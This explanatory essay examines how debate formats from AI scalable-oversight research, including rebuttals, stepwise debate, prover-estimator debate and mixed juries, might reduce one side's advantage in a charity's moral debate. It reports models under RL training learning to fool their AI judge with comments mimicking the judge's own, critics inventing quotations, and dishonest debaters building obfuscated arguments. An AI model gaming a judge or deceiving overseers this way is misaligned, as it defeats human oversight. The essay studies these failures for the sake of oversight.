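Competitive games sometimes correct for an unequal start. In Go, Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives extra points called komi, usually 6.5 or 7.5. Japanese professionals raised komi from 5.5 to 6.5 in the early 2000s because Black was still winning slightly more than half the time. A debate organiser could similarly require more votes for the easier position to win, such as 16 out of 20 instead of 11.

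Komi works because players know that each colour should win half the games between equally good opponents. Moral positions are different, because the sounder one should win more often. An organiser who adjusted the charity debate until each side won half the time would remove the whole 1.41, including any part that came from A being sounder.

Such a handicap would help the worst positions most. Suppose the debater defending the personal trainer's lie about his qualifications wins 4% of debates against an equally skilled opponent. To raise this to 50%, the organiser would have to add 3.18 in log-odds, more than twice the correction in the charity debate. The lie is hard to defend because it is wrong, and the handicap would cancel that difficulty. A debater in training would then do as well by defending the lie as by opposing it.

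Basing the handicap on the type of argument instead of the win rate has the same problem. Suttle and Lillis found that submissions relying mainly on a law's purpose did worse than those relying mainly on its text. They warn that advocates may appeal to purpose when they have nothing better to offer. If so, a bonus for arguments from purpose would mostly reward weak cases. In moral debates, a bonus for positions that need long explanations could also reward weak cases, since a debater may need many steps to make a bad position look acceptable.

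Correcting fairly for the advantage would require some other standard for how often each position should win. Experts could provide one, but they may not agree. Suttle and Lillis had two law graduates compare 180 pairs of arguments for the same side of a case and say which was more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100, when about 90 would be expected by chance. Comparing arguments for opposite sides of a moral question is probably no easier.

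Debaters would be poor judges of what is fair. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, randomly assigned law students to represent one side of a legal argument. Within 40 minutes, they were overestimating their side's chances. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele found a similar effect among competitive debaters, whose beliefs about relevant facts moved about 7.7 points towards the side they had drawn. An organiser could average the forecasts from both sides to cancel the biases, but even a perfect forecast would only predict the win rate, which a side swap already measures.

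Some public debates use the audience's starting opinion as a handicap. The American series Intelligence Squared polls its audience before and after each debate, and the side that gains more support wins. This removes the advantage of initial popularity but leaves any advantage that appears once the debaters begin to speak. A writer at Econlib suspects that the best way to gain votes is to make an appeal that listeners find attractive but have not quite thought of themselves. The first vote already reflects the obvious appeals, and the audience will not follow one that takes a long argument to establish. On this view, the debater arguing for the vaccination programme would still struggle under this rule.

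*Winning a Debate* shows that the rule can also overcorrect. Suppose 80 people out of 100 favour Hanna at the start and 20 favour the vaccines. During the debate, 20 of Hanna's supporters (25%) and 8 of the vaccines' supporters (40%) change sides. The vaccines gain 12 votes and win because Hanna had more supporters to lose, even though the vaccines' supporters were more likely to be persuaded away.

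### Reading a verdict by how surprising it is

The trustees can leave the verdict as it is and adjust how much they learn from it. Suppose A would win 90% of debates if it were the sounder position and 60% if it were not. Before the debate, the trustees think the two positions are equally likely to be the sounder one.

If A wins, the probability that A is sounder is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. If B wins, the probability that B is sounder is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. The trustees learn little from A's win, because A was likely to win either way, and would learn much more from B's, which would be four times as likely if B were sounder.

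The trustees have to supply the two win rates themselves, since no experiment can measure how often A wins when it is sounder. The next table shows the results under other assumptions.

| A wins if sounder | A wins if less sound | Confidence in A after A wins | Confidence in B after B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 95% | 85% | 53% | 75% |
| 82% | 78% | 51% | 55% |

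In the first row, the debate favours neither position, and both verdicts are equally informative. In the last row, A's win rate hardly depends on soundness, so even a surprising verdict is weak evidence. As long as A is more likely to win when it is sounder, a win for B is the stronger evidence whenever the two percentages add up to more than 100. The trustees can therefore know which verdict deserves more weight without knowing exactly how much more, whereas a handicap requires a specific number to subtract.

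The method also changes how they should read a series of debates. With rates of 90% and 60%, one win for B outweighs three for A, and A has to win more than about 77% of the debates before the results favour it. If A won 15 out of 20, it would clearly win by simple majority, but the odds would be slightly better than two to one that B was sounder. If one judge decided all 20, the verdicts would not be independent and the odds would be closer to even.

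The trustees' prior confidence still matters. If they had good reason to be 80% confident in A before the debate, a win for B would lower their confidence only to 50%. They could not justify the 80% by saying that A's case seemed obviously right, because that reaction is part of what makes A easy to argue.

An upset is also less informative if B had the stronger debater. With the skill effect of 0.79 from the side swap, a win for B raises confidence in B to 83% if A had the stronger debater, but only to 75% if B did. Mistakes by the judge also weaken the evidence. If the judge guesses in one debate out of ten, the 80% for equal debaters falls to about 75%.

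The AI judges in the legal experiment changed at least a tenth of their verdicts when the order was reversed, so an unexpected win might come from order alone. If the vaccines win, the trustees should have the judge read the same debate again with the speeches in the opposite order before treating the result as a surprise.

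## Can a different debate format reduce the advantage?

The trustees could also change the debate format so that ease of argument affects the vote less. Researchers have proposed many new formats, mostly to help judges with questions that have known answers. The table lists the main changes, the source of ease each might reduce, and the closest tests.

| Change | What it might reduce | Closest tests |
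|---|---|---|
| Longer turns or extra rebuttals | The cost of defending many steps | Maths, code and logic problems |
| Debating one disputed step | The cost of defending many steps | Physics puzzles |
| Letting a debater overrule the judge | Reliance on a single intuition | None, only theory |
| Mixed juries | Beliefs shared by one kind of judge | Language and toxicity ratings, and moral judgments outside debate |
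| Hiding the conclusion from the judge | Prior belief about the conclusion | Logic problems, in a related form |
| Telling the judge to discount intuitive appeal | Intuitive appeal | Moral debates with an instruction to be objective |
| Scoring the change in opinion | Initial popularity | Public debates, some on moral topics |

None of these tests measured whether the change shrank a position's advantage on moral questions.

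### Longer turns and extra rebuttals

When A's debater attacked one of B's seven steps, the chance that the judge accepted B's whole case fell from 0.48 to 0.27. If B's debater then gets a rebuttal and raises the judge's confidence in that step to 0.8, the chance rises to 0.43. But if A's debater gets another turn and weakens a different step by the same amount, it falls to 0.24, lower than before the rebuttal. Extra rounds therefore help a position that depends on a long chain of steps only if its debater can answer attacks about as fast as the opponent makes them, or speaks last.

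The best evidence on rebuttals comes from mathematics. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style problems. The model wrote a solution, a copy of it criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the final answer was right. The judge's votes were the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, for example by adding comments written to look like the judge's own, and its accuracy eventually fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% rather than 72.6%, and held up through much more training.

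The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. A critic still helped, and letting the solver rebut the critic helped more. With the rebuttal, the model was nearly as accurate as it had been under the normal judge without a rebuttal. In preliminary experiments with the normal judge, the rebuttal made no difference.

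Before the weak judge, critics invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and solvers replied with bold type, capital letters and accusations. The researchers had hoped for a better use of the extra turn, but the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics after a rebuttal. A mathematical error is still an error even if a debater denies it, but Kenton and colleagues warn that on subjective questions a judge may find it much harder to separate sound arguments from merely persuasive ones.

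*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that removing rebuttals made no measurable difference on code and logic problems, where one independent critique provided most of the benefit. That study tested models that had already been trained, so rebuttals could still help during training.

Longer turns are riskier. In early experiments by Kenton and colleagues without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but they also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. In the charity debate, a limit that prevents A's debater from overwhelming the judge with objections also prevents B's debater from defending seven steps. Giving extra words only to B's debater could offset this disadvantage, but it would also help bad positions that need long defences.

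### Debating only the disputed step

B's debater would need fewer words if the two sides argued only about the step they disagreed on. OpenAI researchers tried this with human debaters in 2019, using puzzles from a physics book. One puzzle was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain in *Writeup* that unstructured debates had gone badly. Debaters with the wrong answer dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the discussion away from weak points. Some divided the problem in a misleading way and then made only true claims about the parts.

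Under the new rules, each debater made an argument of two to four claims in at most 250 characters and objected to the other's argument. Each then conceded or challenged the objections. The next round was about one challenged objection, and whoever won the final round won the whole debate. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

This would help B's debater in two ways. If A's debater disputes only the claim about later deaths, B's debater can spend a whole round on it instead of 28 words. B's debater can also challenge the premises that judges usually fill in for A, such as the claim that living nearby gives Hanna a stronger right to help.

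But the format can overcorrect. Suppose each of B's seven steps has an independent 90% chance of being true, so there is a 48% chance that all seven are true. If A's debater can always spot a false step, B wins 48% of the time, as it should. If A's debater has to pick a step blindly, that step is true 90% of the time, so B wins 90% of the debates. The format would then favour long arguments even when they contain a false step.

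In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that obfuscated arguments were a serious problem in their experiments. They call an argument obfuscated when both debaters know its conclusion is wrong, but it has so many steps that neither can find the flaw. If one step in 100 is false and the judge checks ten at random, the judge has only a 10% chance of finding it.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Computers can quickly prove that it is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor RSA-2048 to know which, and nobody has done that. The honest debater can show that the primality test is reliable, but the opponent can answer that this proof must contain a mistake somewhere too.

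A judge might see through that reply. The physics arguments were harder to judge because honest explanations were also long and depended on many steps. A debater can build an obfuscated argument by choosing many relevant claims, each of which would probably be true if the debater's answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. With enough of these claims, an argument for a wrong answer probably contains a false one that supports it, and the debater doesn't need to know which one.

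Moral philosophy has arguments that resemble these. Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox, from 1984, leads by plausible steps to the conclusion that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, flourishing one. Most people reject the conclusion, but philosophers disagree about which step is wrong, and some accept the conclusion. With RSA-2048, a quick test confirms that the dishonest argument has a flaw, but the only sign of a flaw in Parfit's argument is that the conclusion seems wrong. A defender of the conclusion tells the judge to distrust that feeling.

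### Estimating how likely each step is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format in which the opponent does not have to find the flaw in an argument. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims, says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low, and divides that claim again. At the end, a human judge answers a simple question. The prover gains points in proportion to the estimator's error if it named the right direction and loses points if it did not.

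Suppose the prover offers 100 claims, exactly one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator can say that each claim has a 99% chance of being true and that the main claim is false, because one of the 100 must be false. If the prover picks a claim at random and says that 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 points in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so its average gain is zero. In the stepwise format, the prover would usually have won with the same argument.

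The estimator can also cast doubt on a correct argument by giving slightly low estimates to many of its steps. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the steps cannot cause a large error about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number ρ. If each step has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong.

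They give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of the studies do, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. In a chain of seven steps that must all hold, a 1% error in each can add up to 7%, so ρ is 7. With 100 steps, ρ is 100.

The difference affects an honest prover's guaranteed average score, which is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ with d levels of division. With one level, this is 1/16 for the drug claim, 1/49 for the seven-step chain and 1/10,000 for the 100-step chain. The protocol therefore favours positions that rest on many separate considerations over those that rest on one long chain. B's case is a chain, so this solution to obfuscated arguments brings back some of the disadvantage that stepwise debate had removed.

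Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this drawback. They think people should be suspicious of an argument that depends on the precise values of many imprecise judgments, and point out that a debater needs only one stable argument to win. The July 2026 version of their paper corrects the definition of stability because the main theorem in an earlier version contained an error. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which presents a newer protocol, notes that the earlier protocol works only for problems that debaters can divide in a sufficiently stable way.

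### Where the steps end in the charity debate

Suppose A's debater disputes B's claim that a death in eight years is as bad as a death this month. B's debater divides it into three claims: that the forecast already allows for the chance that the programme will fail, that the infants would lose as much by dying as Hanna would, and that the date of a death makes no difference in itself. The judge can check the first claim against the forecast, and A's debater concedes the second, so the next round is about the third.

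B's debater describes a builder who knowingly installs a faulty boiler that will kill a child in eight years. The delay does not seem to make this less serious than installing one that will kill a child this month. A's debater answers that the builder causes a death, while the trustees would only fail to prevent one, and that people have a special duty to someone who already needs rescuing.

B's debater then gives a case without the builder. Two children, both strangers, need the same injection today. Without it, one will die this month and the other in eight years, both at the same age. There is only one dose, and it is certain to work for either child. The debater asks whether dying sooner gives the first child a stronger claim to the dose.

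The judge might say no, in which case B wins the round. But a judge who says yes because the more urgent need comes first is relying on a moral intuition with no further argument behind it. B's debater could describe more cases but has no smaller claim to prove. If the intuition is unsound, dividing the argument has only shown where the mistake is, and another judge might consider that same intuition the soundest part of the case.

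Reaching that question is still useful because the judge must then answer it without Hanna's name or the trustees' other reasons for helping her. The answer may differ from the one implied by a first reaction to her story, but the appeal of an urgent rescue could affect it too.

Agreement on every step may not settle the debate either. Barnes and Christiano let debaters challenge the overall impression by asking which answer is better, given everything said in that round. The debater for A could use that question to argue that a local charity should help Hanna even if later deaths are just as bad. The judge would then need another intuition to weigh the charity's special duty against the number of deaths.

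### Letting a debater overrule the judge

If the judge's intuitions may be wrong, a debate could require arguments that hold up even when the judge makes some mistakes. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes that one debater defend a claim while the other may replace the judge's answers to at most a fraction ε of the questions the judge might face. If both debaters play perfectly, the defender wins only with an argument that would hold up under any set of errors within that limit.

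Suppose the judge might face 100 questions and ε is 3%, so the challenger can overrule three answers. If the defender relies on a seven-step chain, the challenger can win by overruling one step. If the defender has seven separate considerations and needs any four of them, the challenger can remove only three, and the defender wins. If ε were 4%, the challenger could remove four and win.

In the charity debate, the challenger could defeat Hanna's side by overruling the principle that you rescue the person in front of you, and the case for the vaccines by overruling the claim about later deaths. If neither side had a more robust argument, the debate would establish neither position. Hanna's side could no longer win just because the judge shared one strong intuition.

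A's debater might respond with seven reasons to help Hanna, such as her parents' grief, the town's expectations and the near certainty of a cure. If sympathy for a neighbour inflates the judge's opinion of all seven, overruling three will not be enough. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on the proposal, made the related point that people's mistakes are not all random. Fatigue may cause scattered errors, but manipulation can push many answers in the same predictable direction.

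The meaning of ε also depends on which questions count. Even if people answer 99% of everyday moral questions correctly, debaters trained to win might learn to ask mainly about the remaining 1%, so a judge who is reliable in daily life could be wrong throughout the debate. Irving acknowledges this problem. Researchers could instead count only the questions that trained debaters ask, which they can observe, but they would still have to assume that the judge answers nearly all of those correctly.

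Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε, the assumed error rate of the judge. Many of the questions people would want a judge to answer have no known answers, so no one can count the judge's mistakes on them. If the true error rate is 10% and the trustees choose 3%, a false position could still win, but if they choose 30% to be safe, perhaps no moral argument could win.

Dai also drew an analogy with the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given computer program will ever stop. In the analogy, the judge always knows the answer. But the questions relevant to one program are a tiny fraction of the questions about all programs, so a challenger with even a small ε could overrule every relevant answer. The defender could then win only by proving the result without the judge's help. Similarly, if ε is a share of all moral questions, a challenger could overrule all the judge's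 views on deaths in the distant future.

Irving replied that people can sometimes get more accurate answers by using more resources, such as a team of experts with more time. Comparing those answers with the judge's quick ones would give a rough estimate of ε, provided researchers knew which questions to sample. In the charity debate, judges might change 12 out of 100 answers after a week of reflection. That would suggest an ε of at least 12% if reflection makes moral judgments sounder, but it would not count mistakes that judges still make after the week.

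His other suggestion was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on a useful task, such as AI safety research, and then lower it a little. He admitted that this would choose ε for competitiveness rather than safety. The method is also hard to apply to the charity, because there is no agreed measure of moral progress to show when ε is too high. Irving did not address the halting analogy in that reply.

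### Mixed juries

A jury whose members have different beliefs might cancel some of their biases. If A wins 86% of debates before nurses and 60% before health economists (the log-odds of 1.8 and 0.4 imagined earlier), drawing judges equally from both groups would give A about 73%. Mixing the groups would help if they erred in opposite directions. But if A's soundness gave it no advantage, both groups would favour A too much, and so would the mixed jury. The organiser could also change the result by inviting more economists.

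Using different AI models does not guarantee independent judgments. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Because the models made similar mistakes, their votes carried about as much information as two independent votes, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member. If the errors of every pair of n judges have correlation r, a standard formula gives n/(1 + (n − 1)r) effective votes. For nine judges, a correlation of 0.4 gives about two.

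*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Groups of three different models reduced average bias by up to 37% when rating sentiment and 35% when rating toxicity, and adding more judges helped little. Both results are plausible, since averaging can cancel errors specific to individual models but not errors they share.

*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) combines moral judgments from several AI models outside debate. It reports that one outlier can badly distort a simple average and proposes a method that is less sensitive to outliers. Discounting an outlier is sensible if it is answering at random. But Bentham would have been the outlier on a jury in 1785, and discounting him would have made the prevailing view look even stronger.

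A jury can also show that a question is contested without deciding it. *OMIT the Action* (2026) has an AI answer moral dilemmas from five philosophical perspectives, including utilitarianism, deontology and an ethics of care. The paper discards dilemmas on which all five agree and uses disagreement as a sign that the choice is difficult, but it does not treat the majority's answer as correct. If these perspectives disagreed on the charity's question, the trustees would have a reason not to treat an 80% win rate as settling it.

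### Hiding the conclusion

If judges excuse bad arguments for conclusions they already believe, they could be asked to assess each step without knowing which position it supports. For example, one judge might decide whether a later death is as bad as an earlier one without hearing about Hanna or the vaccines. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) gives a reason to try this with AI judges, which may overlook broken reasoning when the final answer is correct.

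If the conclusion were hidden, the judge would need enough skill to assess the reasoning steps. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) argues that checking a chain of reasoning usually takes more ability than judging its final answer. A judge that can't check the steps may accept any reasoning that sounds fluent, and hiding the conclusion would remove the only part it could assess.

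On moral questions, hiding the conclusion also removes evidence, because an appalling conclusion is a good reason to doubt the premises that led to it.

The trustees could keep both assessments. Suppose judges accept each of B's seven steps 95% of the time without seeing the conclusion and 90% of the time after seeing it. The whole chain then passes about 70% of the time without the conclusion and 48% with it, a difference of about 0.9 in log-odds. This comparison would measure how much the conclusion affects B's chances, but not how much of the effect is bias and how much is a reasonable second look at the premises.

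In a milder version, the judge decides whether an argument works before giving an overall opinion. *DERELAB* (2026) tested AI models on logic problems in which new evidence conflicted with their earlier beliefs. It found statistically significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Asking first whether a conclusion followed from the evidence improved the models' answers, and extended reasoning reduced the bias in one model. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) also found that a small model was less affected by length, majority opinion and other distractions when it reasoned before judging. Neither paper shows that a model can separate moral reasons from moral intuitions.

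### Telling the judge to discount intuition

Telling the judge to remain objective would be simpler than changing the format. Carro and colleagues gave their judge this instruction but had no comparison group without it, so we can't tell how much it helped.

People may also fail to notice what influenced them. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 245 human judges explained their verdicts on detective stories. In one story, 85% of the judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 25% of the others, although this comparison included only 50 people. Across the stories, however, none of the reasons judges gave protected them from the biases the experimenters had planted. Someone who sincerely reports ignoring Hanna's name may still have been influenced by it.

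An effective instruction could make judges discount intuition too much. Suppose that, on questions with known answers, it raises accuracy from 45% to 60% where the truth is surprising but lowers it from 85% to 75% where the truth is obvious. It then improves overall accuracy only if more than 40% of the questions have surprising answers. Nobody knows what share of moral questions do. B's case also depends on intuitions, including the one that five deaths are worse than one, so a judge who discounted every intuition would have no basis for choosing either side.

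### Scoring the change in opinion

Intelligence Squared's rule of rewarding the larger gain in support can favour the less persuasive side. *Winning a Debate* gives an example in which 20% of the audience is initially in favour of a motion, 60% against and 20% undecided. After the debate, 30% are in favour, 40% against and 30% undecided. The table shows one way this could happen among 1,000 people. Its smaller counts are calculated from the published percentages.

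| Before the debate | For afterwards | Against afterwards | Undecided afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| For: 200 | 62 | 72 | 66 |
| Against: 600 | 174 | 256 | 170 |
| Undecided: 200 | 64 | 72 | 64 |
| Total | 300 | 400 | 300 |

The side in favour gains 100 people and the side against loses 200, so the side in favour wins easily. But the side against converts a larger share of its opponents (36%, compared with 29% for the side in favour) and wins over more of the undecided. It loses support overall because it started with three times as many supporters as the side in favour.

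Opinions can move this way even if no argument persuades anyone. If a share p of the audience supports a position and each listener switches sides with probability s, support changes by s(1 − 2p). If 80% support Hanna and each listener has a 20% chance of switching, her side loses 12 points. Careless answers to the second poll could cause the same shift, and the side arguing for the vaccines would win.

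Real debates show some of this pattern. *Winning a Debate* covers 88 Intelligence Squared debates. In six of them, one side won under the official rule even though the other converted a larger share of both its opponents and the undecided. One of the six was about legalising assisted suicide. The side in favour started with 63% and gained 4 points, while the side against started with 11% and gained 11 points. The side in favour began with at least 60% in seven debates and won only one of them. The paper still finds the rule reasonably fair for most debates, because few positions start out so popular.

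The American series, now called Open to Debate, has published a similar analysis of 119 debates. Unpopular positions tended to gain support and popular ones to lose it, especially on science and technology. Initial popularity made much less difference on politics and economics. A fixed correction for popularity that was right for science and technology would therefore be too large for politics and economics.

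Scoring each side by the share of opponents it converts is not neutral. *Winning a Debate* finds that, under that rule, positions that started with at least half of the support nearly always won. A small group of opponents may also include a few who are easy to persuade, and converting them produces a large percentage. The trustees could publish the full table of switches, which contains more information than the winner under either rule, but it would still show only who was persuaded.

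### Publishing the debate without a verdict

The trustees might ask for a published report of the debate without a winner. It would include the arguments on both sides, the steps on which the debaters still disagreed and the position advantage. For the charity, the report could include the debaters' agreement on the forecast of five deaths prevented, their disagreement about urgency and the claims of neighbours, and A's win rates of 80% at 200 words and 65% at 2,000. Giving both win rates would make readers less likely to mistake the 80% for the probability that A is right.

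This leaves the hardest judgment to the people responsible for the money. It also shows disagreements that a single verdict would hide. If seven trustees read the same debate, they might find that four reject the claim about later deaths and three reject the special duty to neighbours. They could then discuss those steps for a week instead of treating the AI judge's choice as advice.

But the trustees would become the judges, with the same prior beliefs and limited patience that caused the problem. Hanna's story would still be easier to remember than the argument for the vaccines. Somebody would also have to decide which steps to list as disputed and in what order, and that choice could favour one side.

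Training would be harder too. Irving and colleagues' game rewards the debater the judge prefers, so a debate with no winner gives neither debater anything to learn from. In preliminary mathematics experiments, Kenton and colleagues allowed draws and got results no better than training without a critic. Developers could train debaters with verdicts on questions with known answers and withhold verdicts only on moral ones. They would then have to hope that habits learned from mathematics, such as pointing out real gaps in an argument, carried over to ethics. Kenton and colleagues think the most important open question about their results is whether the benefits of debate transfer to subjects like ethics.

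Researchers could instead reward debaters for predicting which steps a new panel of judges would reject. The panel's votes would show whether those predictions were right, even though the moral question has no answer key. A debater trained this way could warn the trustees that many people would dispute the claim about later deaths. But it would also have learned which moral claims people accept most readily, knowledge it would need to exploit the fact that some positions are easier to argue.
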